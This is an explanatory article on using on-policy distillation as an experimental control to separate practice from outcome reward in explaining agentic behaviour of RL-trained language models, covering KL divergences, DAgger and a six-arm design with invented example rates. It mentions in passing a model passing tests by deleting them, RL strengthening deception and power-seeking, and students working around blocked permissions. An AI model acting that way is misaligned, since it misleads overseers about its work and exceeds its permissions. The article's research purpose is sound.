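# On-policy distillation as a control for separating practice from reward in the training of agentic language models

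## Two explanations for agentic behaviour after reinforcement learning

On-policy distillation is a method for training language models, which read text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). In distillation, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a "teacher" model, usually one that is larger or better at the task. In the on-policy version, the student writes the text it trains on and the teacher evaluates it. Developers use the method partly because it costs little. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 model families all went through it in post-training, the stage that follows general training on large amounts of text.

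On-policy distillation can also serve as a control in an experiment on agentic behaviour. This is behaviour that researchers can measure while a model works through a task with many steps, such as persisting at a goal, working around obstacles or seeking means that are useful for many goals. Models trained with reinforcement learning seem to show more of it than models trained on demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices it made in high-scoring attempts. An outcome reward is a score based on what the whole attempt achieved, such as a correct answer or passed tests.

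Reinforcement learning differs from training on demonstrations in two ways, so it is hard to say why it would make a model more agentic. The model trains on situations that its own choices produced, and it receives rewards for results. The practice might make it more agentic by teaching it to carry on from its own mistakes, or the reward might do so by strengthening whatever gets results. On-policy distillation keeps the practice but drops the outcome reward, so whether it makes a model more agentic should indicate which explanation is right.

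Comparing released models does little to distinguish the two explanations. Developers often combine demonstrations, distillation and reinforcement learning in one pipeline, and the models with the most reinforcement learning also tend to be the most capable.

### One coding task under three kinds of training

A model asked to fix a date-reading function that fails three tests in a code repository may open files, edit them, run the tests and submit its work. A trajectory is the full record of what the model writes and what the tools return. The state, or prefix, at any point is the prompt plus everything the model has generated or observed so far. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that the state of an interactive agent has to include tool outputs and any memory the model can read, because the agent's actions change what it will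 face later.

A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible next token or action a probability in each state. Textbooks on reinforcement learning often call the trained system an "agent" however it behaves, a habit decades older than language models. Under that usage, "reinforcement learning produces agents" sounds true by definition. The term "policy" doesn't imply that the trained system behaves agentically.

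In offline distillation, the teacher performs the task. It opens the date parser, finds that the code swaps month and day, fixes the bug and runs the tests. The student then learns to predict the teacher's trajectory token by token. The targets may be the tokens the teacher wrote, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, or the teacher's probabilities over all possible tokens. Either way, the student trains only on states that the teacher reached.

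On-policy distillation starts with the student's own attempt. Suppose the student misreads the error message, edits a configuration file, runs the tests and gets the same three failures. The teacher computes next-token probabilities at every point of this transcript, including the points after the mistaken edit, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. After the second round of failures, the teacher may put most of its probability on rereading the error message. The test output affects these probabilities because it is part of the transcript, but nobody converts it into a score.

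With outcome reward, the student again makes its own attempt. A script runs the tests on the submission and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Training uses this single number to raise or lower the probability of the student's choices along the whole trajectory. If the student deleted the three failing tests and the script does not guard against that, the deletion receives the same 1 as a real repair. On-policy distillation makes the deletion more likely only where the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does.

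| Training | Who writes the trajectory | Who judges | Object of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline distillation | Teacher | Teacher | Each token, in states the teacher reached |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Teacher | Each token, in states the student reached |
| Reinforcement learning with outcome reward | Student | Test script | The result of the whole trajectory |

*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that offers the technique on its training platform, compares the three methods to ways of learning chess. Training on outcome reward is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Offline distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. On-policy distillation is like having someone grade each of one's own moves.

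The post also gives an example of how much grading tokens can differ from grading results. The answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan is zero, because they melt, but a small student model treats the question as plain arithmetic and gets it wrong. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly, penalises the tokens that begin the phrases leading the student astray. The wrong final answer draws no penalty because it follows predictably from the text before it, whereas an outcome reward would depend only on that answer.

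### Measuring the gap between teacher and student

"Moving the student's probabilities towards the teacher's" needs a measure of distance, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. Write *p* for the teacher's probabilities in some state and *q* for the student's. There are two versions:

- Forward KL = the sum over tokens of *p* × log(*p*/*q*), which averages over the teacher's choices.
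- Reverse KL = the sum over tokens of *q* × log(*q*/*p*), which averages over the student's choices.

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the two models agree exactly, but otherwise they can differ a good deal. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "open" and "edit". The teacher gives each a probability of 0.5, while the student gives "open" 0.99 and "edit" 0.01. With natural logarithms, forward KL is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61. Reverse KL is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64. If the two models' probabilities were swapped, these two values would swap as well.

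| Case | Teacher (open / edit) | Student (open / edit) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student neglects a choice the teacher often makes | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Student often makes a choice the teacher avoids | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

Forward KL mainly penalises the student for leaving out choices that the teacher would make, while reverse KL mainly penalises it for making choices that the teacher would not. In the first case, if the student's probability for "edit" fell towards zero, forward KL would grow without limit, but reverse KL would never exceed ln 2, about 0.69.

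The difference matters most when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to a mixture of several. Minimising forward KL spreads the curve across all the peaks, which puts probability in the troughs between them, where the teacher has hardly any. Minimising reverse KL fits the curve to one major peak and leaves out the others. They prefer reverse KL for text because, they argue, the troughs correspond to low-quality output.

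The choice of KL divergence is separate from the choice of which model generates the trajectories. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) define a version that applies forward KL at states the student reached, and they also test reverse KL and mixtures of the two at such states. An experiment that changes both the divergence and the source of states therefore changes two variables.

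### From imitation learning to on-policy distillation

The idea of practice without reward comes from robotics and game playing, where researchers wanted a learner to copy an expert. The obvious method, training the learner to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, suffers from compounding error. When the learner errs, it enters a state that the expert would not have entered. The recordings contain nothing like that state, so the learner is more likely to err again and move further from what it was trained on. In the date-parsing task, a student that has only studied clean repairs has no example of what to do after editing the wrong file. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) builds on earlier proofs that in the worst case the damage grows faster than the length of the task.

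Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In its simplest form, the learner first trains on a recording of the expert performing the task, then performs the task itself. For every state the learner visits, including those that follow its mistakes, the expert labels the action it would take there. These labelled states are added to the earlier ones, and the learner retrains on the whole collection. As this cycle repeats, the collection fills with states that the learner is likely to meet when it acts alone. An optional variant lets the expert choose the actions for a fraction of the steps, which keeps the early, error-prone policies from visiting states that will not matter later. Ross and colleagues found that the plain version often worked best.

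DAgger was tested on steering a car in a racing game, with a human as the expert, and on playing Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. The learner needs no score from either game, because DAgger minimises disagreement with the expert in the states that the learner visits. The true cost of an action may remain unknown throughout. DAgger is an early example of learning from one's own states without an outcome reward.

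The analysis guarantees an improvement over plain copying only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, meaning that a few steps of expert play bring things back to roughly where they would have been. The same condition applies to language models. For example, if the student has deleted the repository, the teacher's predictions for the next token help it little.

Language models have the same problem because they generate text one token at a time, each conditional on those before. Agarwal and colleagues made the link to DAgger explicit by treating distillation as imitation with an interactive expert, in which the student writes a response and the teacher's token probabilities serve as the expert's labels. Their method, Generalized Knowledge Distillation, has a parameter for the fraction of training data that the student writes. Training is offline at 0 and fully on-policy at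 1, and they place ImitKD, an earlier method from 2020, at 0.5. They began with students that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning because, they argue, a teacher can give useful feedback only on text of adequate quality.

*MiniLLM*, from the same year, uses on-policy training because of its objective. Gu and colleagues minimised reverse KL over whole responses. Reverse KL averages over the student's choices, so estimating it requires responses that the student wrote. Its gradient has the form of a reinforcement-learning update, with the teacher's log-probability minus the student's in place of a reward. However, the training responses do not come purely from the student. Students, especially small ones, sometimes produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly. To suppress this, Gu and colleagues drew each token from a blend of the two models'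 distributions, with a weight of 0.2 on the teacher and 0.8 on the student. Song and Zheng's strict definition requires the states to come from the current student alone, so this procedure counts as a mixture. Papers use the name "on-policy distillation" for all of these procedures, so anyone who wants to isolate the effect of practice has to check for such details.

### The dispute over reward and agency

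Writers on AI safety have also argued about the roles of practice and reward, mostly without an experiment that separates them. *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?* (Leong, 2024) reports a suggestion that much of the danger of powerful AI comes from reinforcement learning, because it strengthens any method that a model tries and finds successful, including deception and the pursuit of power. The post asks whether this is right.

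*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post from the months after OpenAI introduced o1, its first model with extended reasoning, defends the suggestion more fully. According to the post, a model that learns to predict human text has only weak pressure to exceed human ability, and because its training concerns the next token, nothing in that training rewards planning ahead. When a model is rewarded for solving hard problems, planning and strategy raise its score. Its written reasoning only has to lead to a good result, so it may stop reflecting how the model reached its answer. The argument excludes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings make a model more helpful, because on this view it adds little capability. If the argument is correct, a student trained by on-policy distillation should resemble one trained by offline distillation, and the marked rise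 in agentic behaviour should come when outcome reward is introduced.

A commenter under the same post questioned the exemption, asking why reward from human raters does not teach models to plan and deceive if reward in general does. The commenter accepted that reinforcement learning makes a given model riskier, but saw no theoretical reason for this except that the method works better. Of two equally capable systems, the commenter would prefer the one with a weaker text predictor and more reinforcement learning, since more of its reasoning would be in readable text. The reply was that one should not hold capability equal, because the priority is to keep it below a dangerous level. The two sides are partly answering different questions: how training methods compare at equal capability, and what happens when developers add reinforcement learning to the model they have. Experiments can have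 the same ambiguity.

Another position attributes agentic behaviour mainly to training on a model's own samples. A commenter under a post by the pseudonymous writer gwern on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, argued that maximum-likelihood training on fixed data, which teaches a model to copy that data, makes it less goal-directed than repeatedly reinforcing its own samples does. A model trained to copy is still somewhat goal-directed, because predicting a goal-directed writer well requires simulating one. But it has to cover every kind of continuation in the data, whereas repeated reinforcement can trade that coverage for quality.

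This comment combines effects that an experiment can separate. "Reinforcing its own samples" includes practice, since the samples are the model's own, and selection, since something decides which of them to reinforce. It also includes a narrowing of the model's range, which reverse KL can produce without any outcome reward. Agarwal and colleagues found that outputs became less diverse as they moved from forward towards reverse KL with the student's own samples. Practice alone could plausibly raise some measures of agency too. A student trained on many of its own failed test runs, each followed by a teacher's continuation, has learned to keep going after a failure, which would look like persistence to an observer. If practice has this effect, the change should already be visible between offline and on-policy distillation.

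Some of those who answered Leong rejected the terms of the question. They argued that "reinforcement learning" is such a wide label that it alone doesn't explain the result, since one can set up a reward for predicting the right token so that its updates match those of supervised learning. In their view, the result depends on how tightly the training signal constrains the solution. Many policies can make three failing tests pass, whether by repairing the parser, writing special cases for the tested dates or tampering with the tests, but very few match a competent teacher's probabilities at every token. Sparse reward for a distant result leaves room for training to find a solution that nobody intended. It also makes success unlikely, because a model that starts with no relevant skill almost never earns the reward by chance. In practice, training depends on structure from elsewhere, such as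 the knowledge that a language model already has.

One participant doubted that this dependence offers much protection, because a system can have enough structure to learn well and still surprise its makers. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learned board games and video games by building its own model of them, and nobody could have told from its code which chess strategies it would adopt. Defenders of the constraint account replied that the rules of the game still limited what MuZero could become, and that the same method would be more worrying in an open-ended environment. The constraint account treats on-policy distillation as close to training on demonstrations, even though the student generates its own trajectories, because the teacher's judgement determines nearly every choice. It also predicts that rewarding each correct step would produce less unexpected behaviour than rewarding the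 final result, though both are reinforcement learning.

A different reply to Leong argued that a model that does long tasks well has to be a competent agent with some awareness of its own abilities. If reinforcement learning does not teach it these things, something else must. Cutting reward while demanding equal usefulness may then leave the model just as agentic, or require a more intelligent underlying model, which carries its own risks. Another commenter on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* observed that developers can also turn a capable enough language model into an agent without further training, by giving it tools and an instruction to keep pursuing a goal. These arguments weaken the case for removing reward to make models less agentic. They also make measurements harder to interpret, since a student that gives up early may be worse at the task rather than less agentic.

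The objection most relevant to distillation is that if the teacher was trained with outcome reward, it is hard to see why a student that imitates it would be any safer. A perfect copy would behave identically in every state, even if it had never received a reward. On-policy distillation pushes the student towards such a copy in the states it actually visits, where offline copying is weakest. If the student is agentic, the cause could therefore be its own practice or habits copied from the teacher, which had learned them through outcome reward.

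## Choosing the arms and the comparisons between them

A simple experiment would train copies of one model in the three ways described for the date-parsing task, then measure how agentic each copy is. Each training condition is an arm of the experiment. Three arms are too few to separate practice from reward, because the three methods in their usual forms differ from each other in more than one way.

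### Why three arms are too few

Offline distillation usually trains on the teacher's states with forward KL, while on-policy distillation usually trains on the student's states with reverse KL. A difference in their results could come from practice or from the choice of divergence.

A comparison of the two standard methods would get the direction of practice's effect on entropy wrong. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so a model with low entropy makes much the same choices every time. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) trained a small student with every combination of state source and KL direction. Reverse KL lowered entropy and forward KL raised it. Training on the student's own states raised it slightly, an effect two to three times smaller than that of the divergence. Students trained by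 on-policy distillation tend to have low entropy, but this is probably due to reverse KL rather than practice.

Switching from on-policy distillation to reinforcement learning adds a score for the outcome, but it also removes the teacher. *Learn from Whoever Is Right* (2026), a paper on distilling from several teachers at once, leaves outcome-only training out of its controlled comparison because such training changes the objective and uses no teachers. It reports the outcome-only results separately and warns that they do not show which objective is better in general.

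Removing the teacher also changes how much the student can learn from each attempt. As Thinking Machines Lab points out, an outcome reward provides a fixed amount of information per attempt, regardless of its length, whereas a teacher scores every token.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) suggests describing each method by the source of its states and the source of its training signal. Here, KL direction has to count as a third choice.

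### How a divergence between whole responses splits into tokens

The usual pairings of states and divergence have a mathematical origin, which Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, set out. KL can compare the probabilities that two models give to whole responses as well as to single tokens. A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the divergence between responses becomes a sum of divergences between tokens:

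- Forward KL between responses = the sum, over all steps, of token-level forward KL averaged over the states the teacher reaches.
- Reverse KL between responses = the sum, over all steps, of token-level reverse KL averaged over the states the student reaches.

We can extend the earlier two-token example by one step. The teacher gives "open" and "edit" a probability of 0.5 each, while the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The models agree about what follows "open", but after "edit" the teacher gives "test" 0.99 and "submit" 0.01, while the student gives each 0.5. In that state, forward KL is 0.64 and reverse KL is 1.61.

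The teacher reaches the state after "edit" half the time, so forward KL over both steps is 1.61 + 0.5 × 0.64, or about 1.93. The student reaches it 1% of the time, so reverse KL over both steps is 0.64 + 0.01 × 1.61, or about 0.65. The choice of divergence between whole responses therefore also determines whether each state is weighted by how often the teacher reaches it or how often the student does.

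At the level of tokens, either divergence can be computed in states from either model, which gives four objectives:

| Source of states | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Offline distillation with the teacher's full probabilities | Resembles offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record |
| Student | Resembles DAgger | Standard on-policy distillation |

The comparison with reinforcement learning rests on the form of the reverse-KL update, since none of the four objectives uses an outcome score.

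Standard on-policy distillation does not fully minimise reverse KL between responses either, because each update usually treats the sampled text as fixed and ignores how a change in the student would alter the states it reaches. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) notes that the pairing therefore holds for the value of the objective but generally not for its gradient, the direction in which training moves the model. This weakens the case for treating the usual pairings as special.

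KL direction matters less as the student gets closer to the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman show that when the two models' probabilities nearly agree, forward and reverse KL produce almost the same updates.

### Results for the four objectives

Zhao and colleagues tested all four objectives on mathematics. The student was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and the teachers were models from the same family with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Every run used the same problems, lasted 1,000 training steps, and computed the loss over the full vocabulary. One set of runs trained on responses of up to 128 tokens and another on responses of up to 4,096.

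The students were then evaluated on four tests, ranging from school word problems to competition mathematics. The main measure was accuracy averaged over several sampled answers to each problem. Training on the student's states instead of the teacher's added 1.80 points on average, with the teacher, KL direction and response length held fixed. Using reverse instead of forward KL added 2.45 points, with the source of states held fixed.

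| Source of states | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 31.2% | 33.1% |
| Student | 32.5% | 35.5% |

*Mean accuracy across both teachers, both response lengths and all four tests, calculated from the scores that Zhao and colleagues published.*

The effect varied greatly with length, which the averages don't show. With forward KL, using the student's states lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in the 128-token runs but raised it by 4.0 points in the 4,096-token runs. A likely reason is that errors have little room to compound in 128 tokens. Agentic tasks usually run far longer, so a pilot experiment with short trajectories could miss the practice effect or get its sign wrong.

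In the 4,096-token runs, reverse KL pushed entropy close to zero, and students trained on their own states wrote to the 8,192-token limit on nearly every problem. In an agentic task, a student that cannot stop writing might look persistent. A researcher who compared only the standard methods could then mistake this side effect of reverse KL for an effect of practice.

Piskorz and colleagues ran a similar comparison with different models, on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, and found no consistent gain in accuracy from the student's states. The best average was 72% with the student's states and 73% with the teacher's. However, the student's states helped on arithmetic problems harder than those in training.

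The teacher's responses in these tasks averaged only about 100 tokens, so the result is compatible with what Zhao and colleagues found in their short runs. In another experiment with longer mathematical answers, training on student states with reverse KL gave the highest accuracy at the lower of two learning rates, but there was only one run per condition.

The two studies disagree more about reverse KL. Piskorz and colleagues obtained 71–73% with forward KL under every combination of states and learning rate, but 35% to 72% with reverse KL. Their learning rates were 20 and 100 times the rate Zhao and colleagues used, which may explain why reverse KL looked better in one study and fragile in the other. An experiment on agentic behaviour should therefore try each arm at more than one learning rate. Otherwise, an arm may look weak only because the chosen rate suited a different arm.

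### Six arms

Six arms are enough to separate the main changes:

| Arm | Source of states | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| A | Teacher | Forward KL |
| B | Student | Forward KL |
| C | Student | Reverse KL |
| D | Student | Reverse KL plus outcome reward |
| E | Student | Outcome reward alone |
| F | Teacher | Forward KL, weighted by outcome |

All six arms start from the same student and use the same tasks. Every arm with a teacher uses the same teacher, so that no two arms copy habits from different teachers.

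**Practice (A and B).** The practice effect is the change in behaviour caused by training on the student's own states instead of the teacher's, all else equal. Comparing arms A and B isolates this effect if both use the teacher's full probabilities and the demonstrations in arm A are not filtered by success. The supervised baseline in *RL Starts before RL* (2026), for example, is a version of arm F because it uses only teacher responses that passed a check, so the outcome has already influenced what the student sees.

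Arm B can also fail to train. When Nie trained a student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities in the student's own states, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 44.8% to 4%. The method worked once the teacher wrote short continuations from those states and the student learned to predict them. But this would make arm B a mixture, because the teacher writes some of the states. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) describes another way to change the states, by altering the training data to look more like the student's own text while keeping the ordinary supervised loss.

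Comparing arms B and C tests the effect of KL direction, which matters for agentic behaviour because forward and reverse KL respond differently to mistakes. According to *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026), when a student has gone wrong, forward KL responds mainly to the teacher's tokens that would begin a correction, while reverse KL responds mainly to the tokens that continue the error.

Suppose that after editing the wrong file, the student gives "reread" a probability of 0.01 and "edit" 0.99, while the teacher gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The student computes these probabilities from a raw score for each action. The gradient formulas in Piskorz and colleagues give a first push on the score for "reread" of 0.59 with forward KL and 0.05 with reverse KL, about twelve times smaller. Students in arms B and C could therefore learn to recover from errors at very different speeds, even though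 they practise in the same way.

Comparing arms C and D gives the outcome effect, which is the change in behaviour caused by adding outcome reward while the states still come from the student. *Sequential Beats Joint* (2026) shows that reverse-KL distillation and reinforcement learning can both be written as updates that give each sampled token a weight, so arm D can be built by summing the two weights.

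*VASPO* (2026) describes a model trained this way, MiMo-V2-Flash, and several alternatives. One alternative uses distillation on failed attempts and reinforcement learning on the rest. That design would not suit arm D, because it removes the teacher from some attempts while also adding the outcome reward.

The two signals can conflict, for example when the student passes the tests by deleting them and the teacher's signal discourages the deletion. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that in a state where they conflict, a small enough step towards the teacher lowers the expected reward. Behaviour in arm D therefore depends on the relative weight of the two signals. In *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise methods that combine the signals for adding settings and trade-offs such as this one. Researchers should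 choose the weight by task performance on a separate set of problems before they look at agentic behaviour.

Outcome reward may also add little in this form. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports only marginal gains in accuracy from adding it to distillation. In *Residual Advantage* (2026), a model trained on both signals together averaged 26.14 points, only 0.47 more than one trained on outcome reward alone. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning reached 28.39.

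Training in sequence is thus a serious alternative for arm D, but its second stage has no teacher, so comparing it with arm C would again mix two changes. The result also depends heavily on the first stage. When Zhao and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning after long distillation from the smaller teacher, the student trained on its own states with reverse KL fell from about 45% to 36% on one mathematics test, while the one trained on its own states with forward KL rose from about 40% to 45%. Adding the signals gives the cleaner comparison, and training in sequence can then be used to check whether a weak result in arm D comes from how the signals were combined.

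**Comparing D and E.** Arm E is ordinary reinforcement learning, so comparing it with arm D shows the effect of removing the teacher. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* notes that training on outcome reward alone takes far more steps to reach similar accuracy. After the same number of steps, arm E might therefore look less agentic because it has learned less. It helps to compare the arms at equal accuracy as well as at an equal number of steps.

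**A and F: outcome reward on the teacher's states.** In the simplest version of arm F, the student trains only on the teacher's successful trajectories. The blog post *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* observes that with scores of 0 and 1, the simplest form of reinforcement learning does much the same with a model's own samples, because failed attempts contribute nothing to the update.

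Arm F is limited by what the teacher demonstrates. *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (2026), a study of advertising agents, points out that training on a teacher's trajectories cannot directly reward successful behaviour that the demonstrations lack. If the teacher never works around a blocked permission, no weighting of its trajectories will strengthen that behaviour, whereas a student in arm E might discover it by chance and be rewarded.

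Penalising the teacher's failures may not help either. Working with a generator that is not a language model, *MeanFlowAdvantage* (2026) found that negative weights on teacher samples worked poorly. It notes that a bad sample does not show the student which direction would be better. Leaving out failures also removes the states that follow them, so arm F slightly changes the mix of states even though they all come from the teacher.

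### An invented example

Suppose researchers train all six arms, then give each student tasks in which a permission is blocked and record how often the student tries to work around the block. The numbers below are invented.

| Comparison | What changes | Rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | The student's states replace the teacher's | 8% to 11% | 3 points |
| B to C | Reverse KL replaces forward KL | 11% to 13% | 2 points |
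| C to D | Outcome reward is added | 13% to 24% | 11 points |
| D to E | The teacher is removed | 24% to 26% | 2 points |
| A to F | Outcome weights the teacher's trajectories | 8% to 15% | 7 points |

In this example, the gap between offline distillation (A) and ordinary reinforcement learning (E) is 18 points. On the path from A to E through B, C and D, practice accounts for 3 of those points, KL direction for 2, outcome reward for 11 and removing the teacher for 2.

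An experiment with only arms A, C and E would have found differences of 5 and 13 points. A researcher might then have attributed all 5 points to practice, when 2 of them came from KL direction. If arm B had also scored 8%, all 5 points would have come from KL direction and none from practice, but the results for A, C and E would have been the same.

### When the effects depend on each other

In the example, outcome reward adds 7 points on the teacher's states (A to F) and 11 on the student's (C to D). Statisticians call this an interaction, because the size of the reward's effect depends on whose states the model trains on.

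When two changes interact, their combined effect can be divided between them in more than one way. Arms A and D differ by 16 points. If the switch from offline to standard on-policy distillation comes first (A to C), it accounts for 5 points and adding outcome reward accounts for 11. If outcome reward is added first (A to F), it accounts for 7 points and the switch accounts for 9. Both calculations are correct. Four of the 16 points appear only when the two changes occur together, and the data don't determine how to divide them. Averaging the two orders splits those four points equally by convention, which gives 7 points for the switch and 9 for the reward.

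An interaction can also appear on one scale and almost disappear on another. Outcome reward multiplies the rate by 15/8 (about 1.88) on the teacher's states and by 24/13 (about 1.85) on the student's, so there is almost no interaction when the effect is measured in ratios. Someone who cares about the number of extra incidents would use points, while someone who thinks that reward amplifies existing tendencies might prefer ratios. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

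In real experiments, too, the gain attributed to each factor depends on which one is changed first. In Zhao and colleagues' results, standard on-policy distillation beats offline distillation by about 4.3 points. If the states are changed first, they account for 1.2 points and the divergence for 3.0. If the divergence is changed first, the states account for 2.4 points and the divergence for 1.9.

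Piskorz and colleagues found a more extreme case when they told a teacher to reason in Spanish and measured how often its students answered in Spanish. The behavior transferred almost completely in three of the four combinations of states and divergence. Only students trained on their own states with reverse KL largely kept to English. Using the students' own states or reverse KL alone made almost no difference, so when the two changes are made one at a time, nearly all of the effect appears with the second.

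Comparing the 7 points with the 11 also requires caution because the two pairs differ in the form of the loss as well as the source of states. Arm F weights a forward-KL loss, usually by keeping successes and dropping failures. Arm D adds a reinforcement-learning signal to reverse KL, which often penalises failed attempts as well as rewarding successful ones. The extra 4 points could therefore come from either difference.

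A seventh arm could help settle this. It would be arm B with the student's trajectories weighted by outcome, using the same rule that arm F applies to the teacher's. The comparisons from A to F and from B to the new arm would then use the same loss and weighting rule, and would differ mainly in the source of states. The new arm would need enough successful student attempts to train on, which may be hard to get early in training.

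### Which arms to drop first

Arms that train on the student's states require more computation because the student has to generate new trajectories throughout training and the teacher has to evaluate them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that in their 128-token runs with the smaller teacher, each step on the student's states took about 3.6 times as much computation as a step on stored teacher trajectories with saved probabilities.

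It may be possible to reduce the computation these arms need before dropping any. *Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) reports that training only on the opening part of each student response matched full on-policy distillation on long reasoning problems with 2 to 40 times less computation. This is risky for agentic behaviour because many of the relevant states, such as those after a failed test, come late in a trajectory.

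Measurement costs money too, and detecting small effects requires many test tasks. With the invented rates, an 80% chance of detecting the 11-point outcome effect at the usual 5% significance level requires about 190 tasks per arm. The 3-point practice effect requires about 1,500 per arm, and the 4-point interaction requires about 2,400 in each of four arms. These figures are minimums because they treat the tasks as independent and ignore differences between training runs.

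Arm F is the first to drop. It takes little compute to train, but its main use is to detect the interaction, which takes many tasks to measure and is hard to interpret. Without F, any conclusion about outcome reward applies only to training on the student's own states. Arm E can be dropped next if the researchers mainly want to separate practice from reward. Dropping E saves more training compute than dropping F, but it leaves the experiment without reinforcement learning as developers usually run it.

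The remaining four arms still measure the practice effect (A to B) and the outcome effect (C to D). If the budget covers only three arms, A, B and a version of B with outcome reward added are a better choice than A, C and E, because the KL direction then stays the same throughout and each comparison changes one thing.

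## In what sense on-policy distillation has no reward

The comparison between arms C and D measures the effect of outcome reward only if arm C has none. But standard on-policy distillation often runs on reinforcement-learning software. Thinking Machines Lab built its version on an existing reinforcement-learning script. If such a script already penalises a model for drifting from a reference model, replacing the reference model with the teacher can take one line of code. The student samples trajectories, and the script scores every token and applies the usual update. Whether arm C is free of reward depends on what that score contains.

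### The reverse-KL gradient is a policy gradient

A policy gradient, the basic update of reinforcement learning, raises the log-probability of each sampled token in proportion to a reward, or lowers it if the reward is negative.

In a single state, reverse KL is the sum over tokens of *q* × log(*q*/*p*), where *p* again stands for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's. Training changes *q* but not *p*, so the product rule gives a gradient (written ∇) with two parts:

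- The sum of ∇*q* × log(*q*/*p*), which comes from changes in how often the student chooses each token.
- The sum of *q* × ∇log *q*, which comes from changes in the log-ratio itself.

Since *q* × ∇log *q* equals ∇*q*, the part that comes from the log-ratio is just the sum of ∇*q*. Probabilities always add up to 1, so this sum is zero. Applying the same substitution to what remains gives:

- Gradient of reverse KL = the average, over tokens sampled from the student, of log(*q*/*p*) × ∇log *q*.

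Training moves against this gradient, so it weights each sampled token by log *p* − log *q*. This weight is the log-ratio reward.

In the earlier example with "open" and "edit", the log-ratio reward is ln(0.5/0.99), about −0.68, for "open" and ln(0.5/0.01), about 3.91, for "edit". Its average over the student's choices is −0.64, the negative of the reverse KL. This average is never positive and is zero only when the student matches the teacher.

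Unlike a test score, this reward depends on the student's current probabilities. If training overshot and raised the student's probability of "edit" to 80%, the reward for "edit" would become −0.47 and training would push that probability back down. A script that gave a reward of 1 for "edit" and 0 for "open" would keep giving the same rewards as the probabilities changed, so training would push the probability of "edit" towards 100%.

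Programs usually treat the log-ratio as a constant when they compute the update, even though it changes with the student. This is harmless for reverse KL, because the term they ignore sums to zero. *OPD+* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the shortcut gives wrong gradients for other divergences. With forward KL, training with the shortcut reduced accuracy on a tool-use test from 24.6% to zero, while training with the correct weight, *p*/*q* for each sampled token, raised it to 59.0%. If arm B had this bug, it would fail, and the failure could be mistaken for a harmful effect of practice. Computing forward KL over the full vocabulary and differentiating it directly avoids the problem.

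### Credit for the next token or for the whole trajectory

An early token in a trajectory also affects which states come later. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the full gradient for this case. The gradient weights each token by the sum of the log-ratio rewards from that token to the end of the trajectory. Earlier rewards drop out because the token could not have influenced them.

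This is the sequence-level version of on-policy distillation. Recent implementations mostly use a token-level version, which sets the discount factor (how much later rewards count) to zero, so that each token is credited only with its own reward. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that a higher discount factor is more correct mathematically, but found that it did not improve performance.

To see the difference in the date-parsing task, suppose the student can edit either the parser (choice *a*) or a configuration file (choice *b*), and that the student and teacher both give each choice a probability of 0.5. After *a*, the tests pass, and both models give the same probabilities to the next actions. After *b*, the tests fail. The student then repeats its edit with probability 0.9 and rereads the error message with probability 0.1, while the teacher gives each of these actions a probability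 of 0.5. Reverse KL in that state is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.368.

The token-level version only trains the student to reread more often after a failure. It does not push the student towards either file, since the log-ratio for both is zero. The sequence-level version also trains the student to reread, but it penalises *b* for the later disagreement and so moves the student towards *a*.

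How far it moves the student depends on what the student can learn. Suppose the student is too small to change its behaviour after *b*. Under the sequence-level objective, it does best by multiplying the teacher's probability for *b* by e^−0.368, which gives 0.346, and leaving the 0.5 for *a* unchanged. Rescaled to add up to 1, these give a 59% chance of choosing *a*. If the student can learn to match the teacher after *b*, the later disagreement shrinks to zero, the preference for *a* disappears, and both versions end with an exact copy of the teacher.

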